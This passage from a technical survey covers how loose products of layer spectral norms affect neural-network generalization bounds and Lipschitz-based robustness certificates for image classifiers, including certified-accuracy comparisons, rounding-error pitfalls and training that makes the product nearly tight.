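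For three weight matrices and the 60,000 MNIST training images, the limit is 67 if ‖Wₖ‖₂,₁ equals ‖Wₖ‖ in every layer, which happens only when a single unit per layer has nonzero incoming weights. In a random 100 × 100 matrix, ‖Wₖ‖₂,₁ is about 50 times ‖Wₖ‖, and if that ratio holds in every layer, the limit drops to 1.3. Even an exact Lipschitz constant would then barely meet the limit, unless the weights stay close to well-chosen reference matrices.

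A bound that counts weights has a penalty of roughly nh/√m, which is also vacuous for most modern networks. Yet Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found that the spectral bounds were much worse. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the two under the most favourable assumption, that B/γ times the product of spectral norms is about 1. Even then, their spectral bound is tighter only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/n) times its spectral norm, which they don't expect of random weight matrices.

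A vacuous bound can still reflect differences between networks. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularization, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The product was larger for random labels, and it closely tracked the excess error (test error minus training error). It kept growing after the excess error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. They then divided the margins by the other factors in the penalty. By this measure, CIFAR-10 was harder than MNIST, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

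The overestimation factor cancels out of such comparisons if it is similar for all the networks. That is plausible for networks with the same architecture and training method, but much less plausible for networks of different depths, because the factor tends to grow with depth.

### Why a LipSDP value cannot replace the product

LipSDP's bound can be far below the product, so why can't we put the smaller number into the margin bound?

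The proofs depend on how the output changes when the weights change, which can be very different from the Lipschitz constant, which describes how the output changes when the input changes. For example, the linear network whose two shears cancel has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but adding a matrix U to W₁ changes the output by W₂Ux, which can be as long as 10.1 · ‖U‖ · ‖x‖. The second shear amplifies Ux because Ux has not passed through the first shear, which would have cancelled the effect.

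We could instead compute a semidefinite bound for each part of the network from some layer to the output. That would cover errors that start in the middle, but only for the trained weights. Both proofs need a bound that also holds for altered networks, since the covering proof progressively replaces the trained matrices with ones from the finite list, and the PAC-Bayes proof adds noise to every layer at once.

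The largest LipSDP value over all networks whose layer norms are at most s₁, …, sₙ is again the product s₁⋯sₙ. One of these networks has sₖ in the top left entry of each Wₖ and zeros elsewhere. It computes s₁⋯sₙ · ReLU(x₁), so its true Lipschitz constant is the product, and LipSDP can't return less.

The last possibility is to define the class as all networks whose LipSDP value is at most L. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) develops a theory of classification with Lipschitz functions in which 1/L serves as the margin. The LipSDP value is smaller than the product of spectral norms, but a small Lipschitz constant is a weak restriction because so many functions satisfy it. To know an L-Lipschitz function to within γ everywhere, we need its values at points about γ/L apart, and a d-dimensional unit cube contains about (L/γ)^d such points.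 The function can take nearly independent values at these points, so the number of functions we need to distinguish grows exponentially with the number of points.

Golowich and colleagues give the resulting penalty for a network with d inputs. It is proportional to

B · L / (γ · m^(1/d)),

where they use the product for L, though any valid upper bound would do. This bound depends on no other norm and not on depth. But for MNIST, with 784 inputs, halving the penalty takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as much data, or about 10²³⁶. Reducing L by a factor of 1,000 would still help, since the penalty is proportional to L, but adding data would make almost no difference.

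Images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel arrays, which may reduce the amount of data needed. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) gives an algorithm whose accuracy depends on the data's doubling dimension, which measures how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. If that dimension were 20 and replaced d in the formula, halving the penalty would still take about a million times as much data.

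### Lower bounds for the whole class

The spectral bounds rest on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. We give each training input xᵢ a random sign εᵢ, find the function f in the class that makes

(1/m) · Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ)

as large as possible, and average this maximum over the signs. If the class can match random signs well, low training error is weak evidence of low test error.

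Bartlett and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most r, the complexity is at least a constant times rB/√m when all inputs have length B. To see why, consider a network whose first layer computes ReLU(v·x) and ReLU(−v·x) for a unit vector v. The middle layers pass these two values on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and multiplies by r/2, so the network computes (r/2) v·x. The first matrix has norm √2 and the last has norm r/√2, so the product of the norms is r. If v points along Σ εᵢxᵢ, which typically has length about B√m, the average above is about rB/(2√m).

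No argument based on Rademacher complexity can therefore remove the product if it assumes nothing about the weights except their spectral norms. Such an argument also can't replace the product with the norm of the multiplied-out matrix, ‖Wₙ⋯W₁‖, because, as Bartlett and colleagues note, this norm can be 0 in a ReLU network whose output isn't always 0.

Golowich and colleagues add a factor of √h to the lower bound, so spectral norms alone can't give a guarantee independent of width. Their result is weaker because it applies only to a particular set of inputs, and because for networks with more than one layer it uses an activation that doesn't act on each unit separately, unlike ReLU.

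They also show that the factor of √h disappears if we limit Frobenius norms instead. Their upper bound is then proportional to √n times the product of the Frobenius norms, but that product can be hundreds of times larger in a deep network. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the bound again grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ.

The product can exceed a trained network's Lipschitz constant by many orders of magnitude because the network's layers are misaligned or badly scaled. It is still unavoidable here because it is tight over the class of all networks with the same layer norms, some of which have perfectly aligned layers.

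The trained network's norms appear in the bound only because they determine the smallest class that contains the network. As Golowich and colleagues explain, we prove the bound for a series of classes, each with twice the complexity limit of the one before, so that all the bounds hold at once with high probability. After training, we find the first class that includes our network. The guarantee then has to cover the worst network in that class.

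The lower bounds limit what this kind of proof can achieve, but they don't imply that trained networks have high test error. To get a better guarantee, we need a smaller class of networks, defined by some property that trained networks have and the aligned ones lack.

### Choosing the weights with the smallest bound

Diagonal rescaling changes the product but not the function, so the bound for a given function depends on which weights we use to represent it. We can choose the weights that give the smallest bound, even after training. The theorem covers all weights at once, so it applies to the rescaled network, and the resulting bound also holds for the original because both networks have the same test error.

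Multiplying one whole layer by a constant and dividing another by it leaves the product unchanged, along with the ratios of norms in both penalties if the reference matrices are zero. Neyshabur and colleagues use this in their proof to give every layer the same spectral norm. Rescaling individual units can reduce the product, but it also changes the other norm terms. The table shows both penalties, without the factors that rescaling leaves unchanged, for the network with W₁ = diag(10, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 10).

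| Quantity | Original weights | After rescaling | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 100 | 10 | 10× |
| Bartlett and colleagues' penalty | 311 | 56.6 | 5.5× |
| Neyshabur and colleagues' penalty | 142 | 20 | 7.1× |

The improvement is smaller for the penalties because rescaling spreads the weight more evenly over the units, which raises the other norms relative to the spectral norm. This effect can be much stronger in wide layers. We should therefore minimize the whole penalty instead of the product. For example, with W₁ = diag(1, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 0.01), the product already equals the true constant, 1, so rescaling can't lower it. But rescaling the second unit so that both matrices become diag(1, 0.1) lowers Bartlett and colleagues' penalty by 26%.

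If we set the reference matrices Mₖ to the initial weights and training changes the weights only slightly, ‖Wₖ − Mₖ‖₂,₁ is small. But rescaling the units after training can move the weights far from Mₖ and make this norm large. We can't simply rescale Mₖ in the same way, because it must not depend on the training data.

PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. According to *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), weight distributions that represent the same ReLU function can have arbitrarily different divergences. The paper studies versions of the bound that rescaling the weights doesn't affect, and tests how rescaling changes existing bounds for MNIST networks.

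Some PAC-Bayes bounds do fall below 1. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained one on MNIST by optimizing the noise numerically instead of deriving it from layer norms. Their bound applies to a network with random noise in its weights. Arora and colleagues object that it gives little insight into which properties make a network generalize.

Besides rescaling the weights, we can replace them with any others that give the same function. For example, the earlier dead-unit network always outputs 0, so we can set both its weights to 0, and the penalty that depends on them disappears. Finding the best weights for a given function is hard in general, but it is easier if the network only has to compute nearly the same function.

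### Compressing the network

Arora and colleagues start from this weaker requirement. Suppose a simpler network g has scores within γ of the original's on each of the m training examples. If g has q parameters, each with at most r possible values, g's test error is at most the share of training examples on which the original's margin is γ or less, plus a penalty of order √(q · ln r / m).

They use this to give a short proof of Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. In each weight matrix, they discard all singular values below δ‖Wₖ‖, where

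δ = γ / (3nB · ‖W₁‖⋯‖Wₙ‖).

This choice keeps the total error within γ even if every later layer amplifies the error as much as possible. The number of remaining singular values is at most (‖Wₖ‖_F/‖Wₖ‖)²/δ², so it can grow with the square of the product. If the product is 1,000 times too large, the calculation allows for up to a million times as many singular values as necessary, and may remove none.

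In trained networks, errors grow much less than this. Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time in VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the input's norm, and its relative effect shrank rapidly in later layers.

This happens because random noise spreads over all directions, while the values that carry the image tend to lie along the directions that a layer stretches most. Take a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 8 and 99 of 1. It lengthens an input along its top direction by a factor of 8, but random noise by a factor of only about 1.28. The noise therefore becomes about six times smaller relative to a signal along that direction, but the product bound uses the full factor of 8 for the noise too.

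Arora and colleagues measure this with the layer cushion, the largest number μ such that

‖Wₖa‖ ≥ μ · ‖Wₖ‖_F · ‖a‖

for the values a that enter layer k on every training example. In the 100 × 100 example, μ is 0.63 for an input along the top direction. A similar quantity, the interlayer cushion, covers the Jacobian across several layers. Large cushions mean that the later layers do little to amplify a random error, so the network can tolerate more compression. To use this, Arora and colleagues compress the layers with a randomized method that produces errors resembling Gaussian noise.

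They report bounds orders of magnitude better than earlier ones and better than counting parameters. The bounds may still exceed 1, because networks like VGG-19 have millions of weights and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The guarantee also covers only the compressed network, because the cushions come from the training examples and the original and compressed networks might disagree on new ones. *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021) works with closely related quantities and derives a generalization bound for fully connected networks from a data-dependent compression scheme.

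### Measuring hidden layers and Jacobians

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, obtain a guarantee for the original network by weakening the condition on the noise. Neyshabur and colleagues require that most noise is harmless on all inputs at once, and they use the product of spectral norms to ensure this. Nagarajan and Kolter require only that, for any given input, most noise is harmless, so the harmful noise may differ between inputs.

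They replace the product with the lengths of the hidden layers' outputs and the norms of the Jacobians between layers, both measured on the training data. Good values there don't guarantee good values on new data, so they have to prove that these properties generalize. The proof takes the properties in order, from earlier layers to later ones. Once the earlier layers' properties hold on most new inputs, the next layer's properties change little under noise on those inputs, and a PAC-Bayes argument then extends them from the training data to new data.

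The argument also requires that the noise doesn't switch any ReLU unit on or off. The bound is therefore inversely proportional to the smallest absolute input to any ReLU unit on any training example, so a single input near 0 can make the bound enormous. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the terms on MNIST networks with 40 units per layer.

| Term in the bound | Size |
|---|---|
| Hidden-layer and Jacobian terms | typically 1 to 100 |
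| Equivalent term with the product of spectral norms | as large as 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Smallest-value term, all training examples | orders of magnitude above 10,000 |
| Smallest-value term, without the worst 5% of examples | about 10,000 |
| Smallest-value term, without the lower half of units in each layer | about 100 |

The hidden-layer and Jacobian terms grew with depth as 1.57ⁿ and the product term as 2.15ⁿ, so ten more layers increase their advantage over the product term by a factor of about 23. But the smallest-value term outweighed this advantage at most depths. The complete bound was orders of magnitude larger than the product-based bounds for shallower networks and became smaller only at depth 28.

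The complete bound is far above 1 in practice. Even the most favourable version in the table, which leaves out half the units and isn't a valid bound, would probably be vacuous. With eight layers and all 60,000 MNIST training images, that version is about 20 times the distance the weights moved during training, ignoring constants and logarithms. The weights could therefore move a total of only about 0.05 before the bound exceeded 1. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to their condition on the gates and suggest allowing a small share of the gates to switch.

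Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoid the smallest-value term by using smooth activations, whose slopes change gradually. They also measure hidden-layer lengths and Jacobian norms on the training data, but they build these measurements into the loss. The new loss equals the original as long as every measured quantity is within its limit, and rises to its maximum as any quantity approaches twice its limit.

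This avoids the lower bounds for norm-constrained classes. A network with very large Jacobians at the training inputs could fit random labels, but its new loss on those inputs would be the maximum whatever the labels were. A network that stays within the limits on the training data incurs no added penalty there. The new loss is never below the original loss, so a bound on the new loss also bounds the original loss on unseen data.

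For a network that classifies all m training examples correctly with margin γ, the largest part of the simplified bound is

(σ/γ + n³σ²) · t · (1 + Σ ‖Wₖ‖₂,₁^(2/3))^(3/2) / √m,

where σ is the largest norm of any Jacobian between layers and t is the largest length of any input or hidden layer. The theorem assumes that both are at least 1. If σ and t stay moderate, the bound grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially.

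The powers still make the bound large. With 16 layers and 50,000 training images, n³/√m alone is 18, so the simplified bound is vacuous before we include any weights. Wei and Ma say that their full theorem is tighter because it treats each Jacobian norm separately instead of using the largest everywhere. They measured its leading term, the sum over layers of hidden-layer length times Jacobian norm, divided by the margin. In a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, this term was much larger when they trained without batch normalization, a technique that usually improves test accuracy. They also found that penalizing the Jacobians during training improved test performance, which suggests that these quantities matter even where the bound is too large to use.

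### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for quantities that describe a trained network better than its layer norms do. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) replaces Neyshabur and colleagues' perturbation formula with a first-order approximation. The approximation uses the Jacobian of the output with respect to each layer's weights, so the noise can be larger in directions that hardly affect the output. This reduces one scaling factor in the bound from h² to the number of classes, or from a million to 10 for a network with 1,000 units per layer and ten classes.

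However, the paper bounds this Jacobian by the length of the input times the spectral norms of all the other layers, so only one factor is missing from the product. Measuring the Jacobian on the training data would avoid this product, but we would again have to show that the measurements generalize. A first-order approximation is also reliable only while few gates switch, which is the condition that made Nagarajan and Kolter's bound so large.

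A different approach in 2025 was to limit the rank of each weight matrix. According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the resulting bounds replace the width factors with ranks but keep the product of spectral norms. They can therefore improve the factor of √h, but not the part that grows exponentially when the layer norms exceed 1. The same paper describes other work from 2025 that interpolates between product-based bounds and parameter counting. These bounds depend less on the norms as they depend more on the ranks.

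*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* also argues that rank limits on the weights miss the relevant structure, because experiments find low rank in a network's features rather than in its weight matrices. The paper's bound uses a "Riemannian dimension" that adapts to the features the network learns. Like the cushions and Jacobian norms, this dimension depends on how the weights act on actual inputs, which the spectral norms of separate layers don't measure.

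## What the loose product does to robustness certificates

A robustness certificate concerns only the trained network, so it can use any valid upper bound on that network's Lipschitz constant. We can replace the product with a LipSDP value or a local bound, which we couldn't do in the proofs of the margin bounds. Every reduction in the bound enlarges the certified radius.

### From a margin to a certified radius

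Suppose class i has the highest score at input x, and let j be any other class. If we add a change δ to the input, the vector of scores moves by at most L · ‖δ‖. The lead fᵢ − fⱼ can shrink by more than that, because one score can fall while the other rises. If the two scores move by −s and s, the score vector moves by √2 · s but the lead shrinks by 2s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality nothing worse can happen, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. Class i therefore stays ahead of every other class as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

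margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the lead over the runner-up. This is the certified radius in Brau and colleagues' theorem. Their theorem also covers other norms, and when we measure changes by their largest entry, the factor √2 becomes 2. The certificate guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct, which is why certified accuracy counts only the images that the network also classifies correctly.

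If our value for L is k times too large, the certificate is still true, but the network needs k times the margin to certify a given radius.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, bound each score difference separately. Write wᵢ for row i of the last weight matrix. The difference fᵢ − fⱼ depends on the last hidden layer only through wᵢ − wⱼ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most

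Lᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

The certified radius is then the smallest value of (fᵢ − fⱼ)/Lᵢⱼ over all other classes j. It is never smaller than the radius from the single product, because ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most √2 · ‖Wₙ‖.

The certified radius can be much larger when the rows are similar. With rows (3, 0) and (3, 1), √2 times the spectral norm is about 6.1, but the rows differ by a vector of length 1, so the radius grows about sixfold. The first hidden unit raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the label. We have to check every class, because the runner-up may not be the one that limits the radius. If class A leads B by 2 and C by 3, and the Lipschitz constants of those score differences are 1 and 6, the radius is 2 for B but only 0.5 for C.

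Once we have these constants, certification takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network, according to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). But the sharper form improves only the last factor, so any overestimate from the earlier layers remains.

### A margin of 10 in a ten-layer network

Take Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network and assume that the winning class leads by 10.

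| Constant | Value | Radius for a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 4,500,000 | 0.0000016 |
| SeqLip (approximate) | 820,000 | 0.0000086 |
| Sampled lower bound | 107.8 | 0.066 |

The true Lipschitz constant L is at least 107.8, so no valid global constant can certify a radius above 0.066 with this formula. The last row is therefore an upper limit on the certified radius, not a certificate. Better bounds on L could enlarge the radius by a factor of up to 42,000.

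If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the product's radius is about 1/2,500 of one brightness step in one pixel, so it covers no other 8-bit image. The ceiling would give a modest guarantee, allowing one pixel to change by about 17 steps or every pixel by a little over half a step. Tobler and colleagues certify MNIST images at a radius of 0.3. This network would need a margin of at least 46 to be certified at that radius.

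The ceiling comes from using a global Lipschitz constant. Annealing found the norm of 107.8 away from the data, and the largest norm at a data point was 38.3. If the constant in a ball around some image were 38.3, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of 0.18, provided the ball's radius was at least 0.18. A local constant is only guaranteed to hold inside its ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and the radius from the formula.

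We can see what remains after all this in the three-unit network from the section on local bounds,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 5) + ReLU(2x₂ − 4) + ReLU(2x₁ − 2).

Suppose a classifier predicts class A whenever f is below 8. At the origin f is 5, so class A leads by 3. (The constants below apply to the lead itself, so there is no factor of √2.)

| Method | Constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 3.87 | 0.77 |
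| Exact global constant | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| Exact local constant, ball of radius 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True distance to the boundary | – | 1.67 |

Even the exact global constant certifies only half of the true distance, because the formula applies the steepest slope over the whole distance. The local constant is correct but holds only inside its ball, and a larger ball has a constant of 3. In this example we can recover the whole distance by using both local constants in turn. The lead shrinks by at most 1 over the first unit of distance and by at most 3 per unit after that, so it can't reach 0 before a distance of 1 + 2/3.

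### What large and small constants imply

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant proves robustness if it is small relative to the margin. The bound must be compared with the margin because multiplying the last layer by 1,000 makes the Lipschitz constant and every margin 1,000 times larger without changing any predicted label.

A large upper bound does not prove that a network is vulnerable. The dead-unit network with a product of a million has a constant output, so a classifier that applies a fixed threshold to this output never changes its label. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent for this reason. Heavy data augmentation may make a network hard to fool without making its robustness provable. A linear classifier can be certified exactly, but its certified radius can still be tiny.

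A large Jacobian norm at a tested input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so some small change there must move the scores a lot relative to its size, but the label may not change. If the two scores are 1000x + 1 and 1000x, the Jacobian norm is about 1,414 everywhere, yet the first class always leads by exactly 1. (The separate constant for the score difference is 0 here, so the sharper certificate's radius is unlimited.) The steep part may also be too short to matter. In the earlier network of 100 units with slightly unequal biases, a slope of −50 changed the output by only 0.05 in total.

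To prove vulnerability, we need an actual input that the network labels differently. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, searches for one by repeatedly stepping in the direction that most reduces the lead while staying within the allowed distance. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a CIFAR-10 classifier at a radius of 0.141. The product certifies 46.1% of the test images, whether or not their labels are correct, and attacks succeed on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose, which is likely, though a stronger attack might also break some of these images.

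### Certified accuracy on the same networks

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the product with LipSDP and several verifiers, which try to prove directly that no input in the ball changes the label. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on 200 test images. The product column uses the sharper form with separate score differences. "Branch and bound" is the best of three verifiers that split the problem into cases and were allowed up to 300 seconds per image.

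| Network | Radius | Product | LipSDP | Bound propagation | Branch and bound | SDP-CROWN | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 29 | 30.5 | 1.5 | 41 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 0 | 19.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 0.094 | 39 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 | 49 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 0.094 | 33 | – | 0 | 3 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
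| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 0.094 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 36 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 0.031 | 47.5 | – | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

The product does surprisingly well. It beats ordinary bound propagation on every network, and it beats branch and bound on all but the first. For ConvLarge it takes 1.2 seconds in total, compared with 73 seconds per image for SDP-CROWN. However, Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks with a penalty on their spectral norms, because otherwise the certificates would have been vacuous. Such training makes the product much tighter, as the next section explains, so we can't infer from these results how the product would do on ordinarily trained networks.

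The same training left little excess for LipSDP to remove, which explains why LipSDP adds at most 2 percentage points, or four images out of 200. Certified accuracy from the product still falls well short of the accuracy under attack, and for the fully connected network most of this shortfall is avoidable. A semidefinite relaxation of the verification problem itself certified 53% of the images, compared with about 30% for the product and LipSDP. That is almost the 54% that survived PGD, although the relaxation needed about 18 minutes per image. Much of the loss seems to come from using one global constant for every image, since a tighter estimate of that constant barely helped.

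Bound propagation fails here because it tracks an interval for every unit, so it first encloses the Euclidean ball in a box. The box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, a factor of about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. SDP-CROWN keeps the ball and adds one parameter per layer, which tightens the bound by a factor of up to √n in a simple one-layer case. To limit how far each hidden layer's activations can move, it can use the product of the spectral norms up to that layer, so a very loose product could weaken SDP-CROWN too.

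Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, tested networks trained without a penalty on the product. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and let every pixel change by up to 2/255. A CIFAR-10 network called ConvBig kept 74.0% accuracy under the PGD attack, but the verifier αβ-CROWN could certify only 1.5%. For a larger network, the figures were 74.1% and 0.2%. The networks' true robustness may be close to the PGD figures, but the verifier couldn't prove it within its limit of 300 seconds per image.

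Han and Kim also report local Lipschitz constants, measured in the maximum norm, for a smaller network, CNN-B. One of the networks uses linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022. Grafting substitutes linear functions, which need no approximation, for some of the ReLUs that might switch within the region. Han and Kim's version prioritizes the ReLUs that most affect the local constant.

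| Training of CNN-B | Local constant | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| Certified (interval bounds) | 20.82 | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial with grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |

Certified accuracy rises as the local constant falls, but both networks with smaller constants are less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one. The grafted network is easier to verify but somewhat easier to attack, so its higher certified accuracy isn't evidence that the original network was less robust.

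Han and Kim didn't test the product or LipSDP. For an ordinarily trained network, the best available comparison is the shallow MNIST classifier that Kuang and colleagues used to test rescaling. With an assumed margin of 10, its product of 26.78 gives a radius of 0.26, and the semidefinite bound of 17.88 gives 0.40. So even the plain product can give a useful certificate when the network has only two hidden layers.

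### When the computed product is too small

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant lowers certified accuracy, but underestimating it invalidates the certificate. The product can be too small if it leaves out batch normalization or overlapping max-pooling, as we saw at the start, or if the layer norms are computed inaccurately.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. If it stops 1% short in each of ten layers, the product is about 10% too small and every certified radius is about 11% too large. Leino and colleagues ran it until the estimate converged to a tolerance of 0.00001, but a stable estimate may still be wrong. For the matrix diag(2, 1) and a starting vector of (0.000001, 1), the first two estimates are both 1 to ten decimal places, so the rule would stop there, although the norm is 2. A random start is very unlikely to be that bad, and in practice the error seems to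 be small. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images with guaranteed upper bounds, compared with 95.76% using Leino and colleagues' code.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. The spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M, and the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. We therefore replace M with MᵀM several times, take the Frobenius norm, and take one square root for each replacement. For diag(2, 1) this gives 2.236 with no replacement, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two. For a matrix with 512 rows, the result after 12 replacements is at most 0.08% too high, whatever the entries. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* introduced the method and extended it to convolutions. The plain Frobenius norm is also never too low, but Murray found that it overestimates each hidden layer's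 norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the whole product by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

The norm of a convolution can be larger than the norm of its filter written as a matrix with one row per output channel, because the patches overlap. It is never smaller, because an image that is zero outside one patch can already be stretched by that much. For example, a 3 × 3 filter of ones has a norm of 3 when written as a row, but the convolution has a norm of 9, since it multiplies every pixel of a constant image by 9 when the image wraps around at the edges. Each pixel appears in at most k² patches of a k × k filter, so using the matrix's norm for the layer can give a value too small by a factor of up to k. Over ten layers of 3 × 3 filters, the product could be almost 60,000 times too small. Multiplying each layer's value by k gives a valid upper bound, and Gram iteration or the Fourier calculation gives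 a tighter one.

Ordinary programming errors can do even more damage. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network without robust training and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the product essentially unchanged. A faulty normalization step in Leino and colleagues' code returned tiny constants for the resulting network, and the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. They also found the program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius. Their own certifier has a machine-checked proof that its code returns upper bounds.

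### Rounding errors

The proof of the certified radius assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, both for linear models with exact certificates and for a neural network with a conservative radius from a verifier. As a defence, it proposes interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards.

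Tobler and colleagues removed rounding from the certifier by using exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version of Gram iteration uses ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, keeps track of the rounding error and adds it to the result. It takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

Rounding in the network itself remains a problem. It can make the output jump by a fixed amount between arbitrarily close inputs, so the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. Murray searched for images that Tobler and colleagues' certifier had wrongly certified. With 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found such images for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ and very close to a decision boundary. At the usual radii, Murray found no false certificate for any test image. A loose product helps here,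 because the excess in L leaves room for small rounding errors.

An attacker who controls the weights can use up that room. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the product ignores biases, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, and the resulting rounding errors are larger than small differences between scores. The search found false certificates for 24 test images. Similar changes gave 204 for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 for CIFAR-10.

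Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network but requires a larger lead. Class i must lead each class j by more than Lᵢⱼ · ε + E, where ε is the radius and E bounds the rounding error at every input in the ball. This test rejected every false certificate the searches had found. The table shows its effect on certified accuracy for the original networks.

| Network | Radius | No allowance for rounding | Calculated E | Rounding at x measured | Hidden values measured too |
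|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.28% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 78.94% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 25.57% | 27.52% |

The product causes part of the large loss on CIFAR-10. Larger numbers have larger rounding errors, so E depends on how large the hidden values can get. The calculation bounds them by multiplying the product of the layer norms by the length of the whole input, about 29. The last column instead comes from measuring the hidden values at x in a 64-bit run and applying the product only to the change of 0.141.

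## Training networks so that the product is nearly tight

Ordinary training leaves the product loose because the loss depends only on the network's outputs, and many sets of weights give the same outputs. For example, in the earlier ReLU network with W₁ = diag(10, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 10), rescaling the first unit by a factor λ between 1 and 10 leaves an ordinary loss unchanged but lowers the product to 100/λ. If we add the product to the loss, gradient descent increases λ to 10, where the product equals the true constant of 10.

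Kuang and colleagues think that this freedom in the weights explains why the product became nearly tight in an experiment from 2021.

### Putting the product into the loss

That experiment comes from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced GloRo Nets, classifiers with an extra class meaning "not certified". If i is the predicted class and ε the radius we want, the extra class's score is the largest value of fⱼ + Lᵢⱼ · ε over the other classes j, where fⱼ is the score of class j and Lᵢⱼ is the product-based Lipschitz bound for fᵢ − fⱼ. The extra class has the highest score exactly when the certificate fails. Since it is never the correct label, an ordinary classification loss penalizes every training image that the network classifies correctly but can't certify.

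Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3, and ε is 0.3. If Lᵢⱼ is 4, the extra class scores 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 and the image is certified. If Lᵢⱼ is 8, the extra class scores 5.4, which is more than 5, so the image isn't certified. Doubling the last layer's weights wouldn't help, because it would double both the lead and Lᵢⱼ, and training has to increase the lead relative to the bound.

Power iteration adds little computation to training, because each training step can continue from the previous step's vectors. Stopping after a few iterations may underestimate the norms, but this does no harm during training as long as we compute a valid bound afterwards.

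Leino and colleagues then searched for the steepest slopes by optimization, both globally and in the balls around the test images.

| Dataset | Product | Largest slope found | Slope ÷ product | Average of the largest slopes near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

The overestimation factors are therefore at most about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1. The CIFAR-10 network has eight weight layers, so its product is too high by a factor of less than 1.05 per layer, compared with 6.3 for ResNet50.

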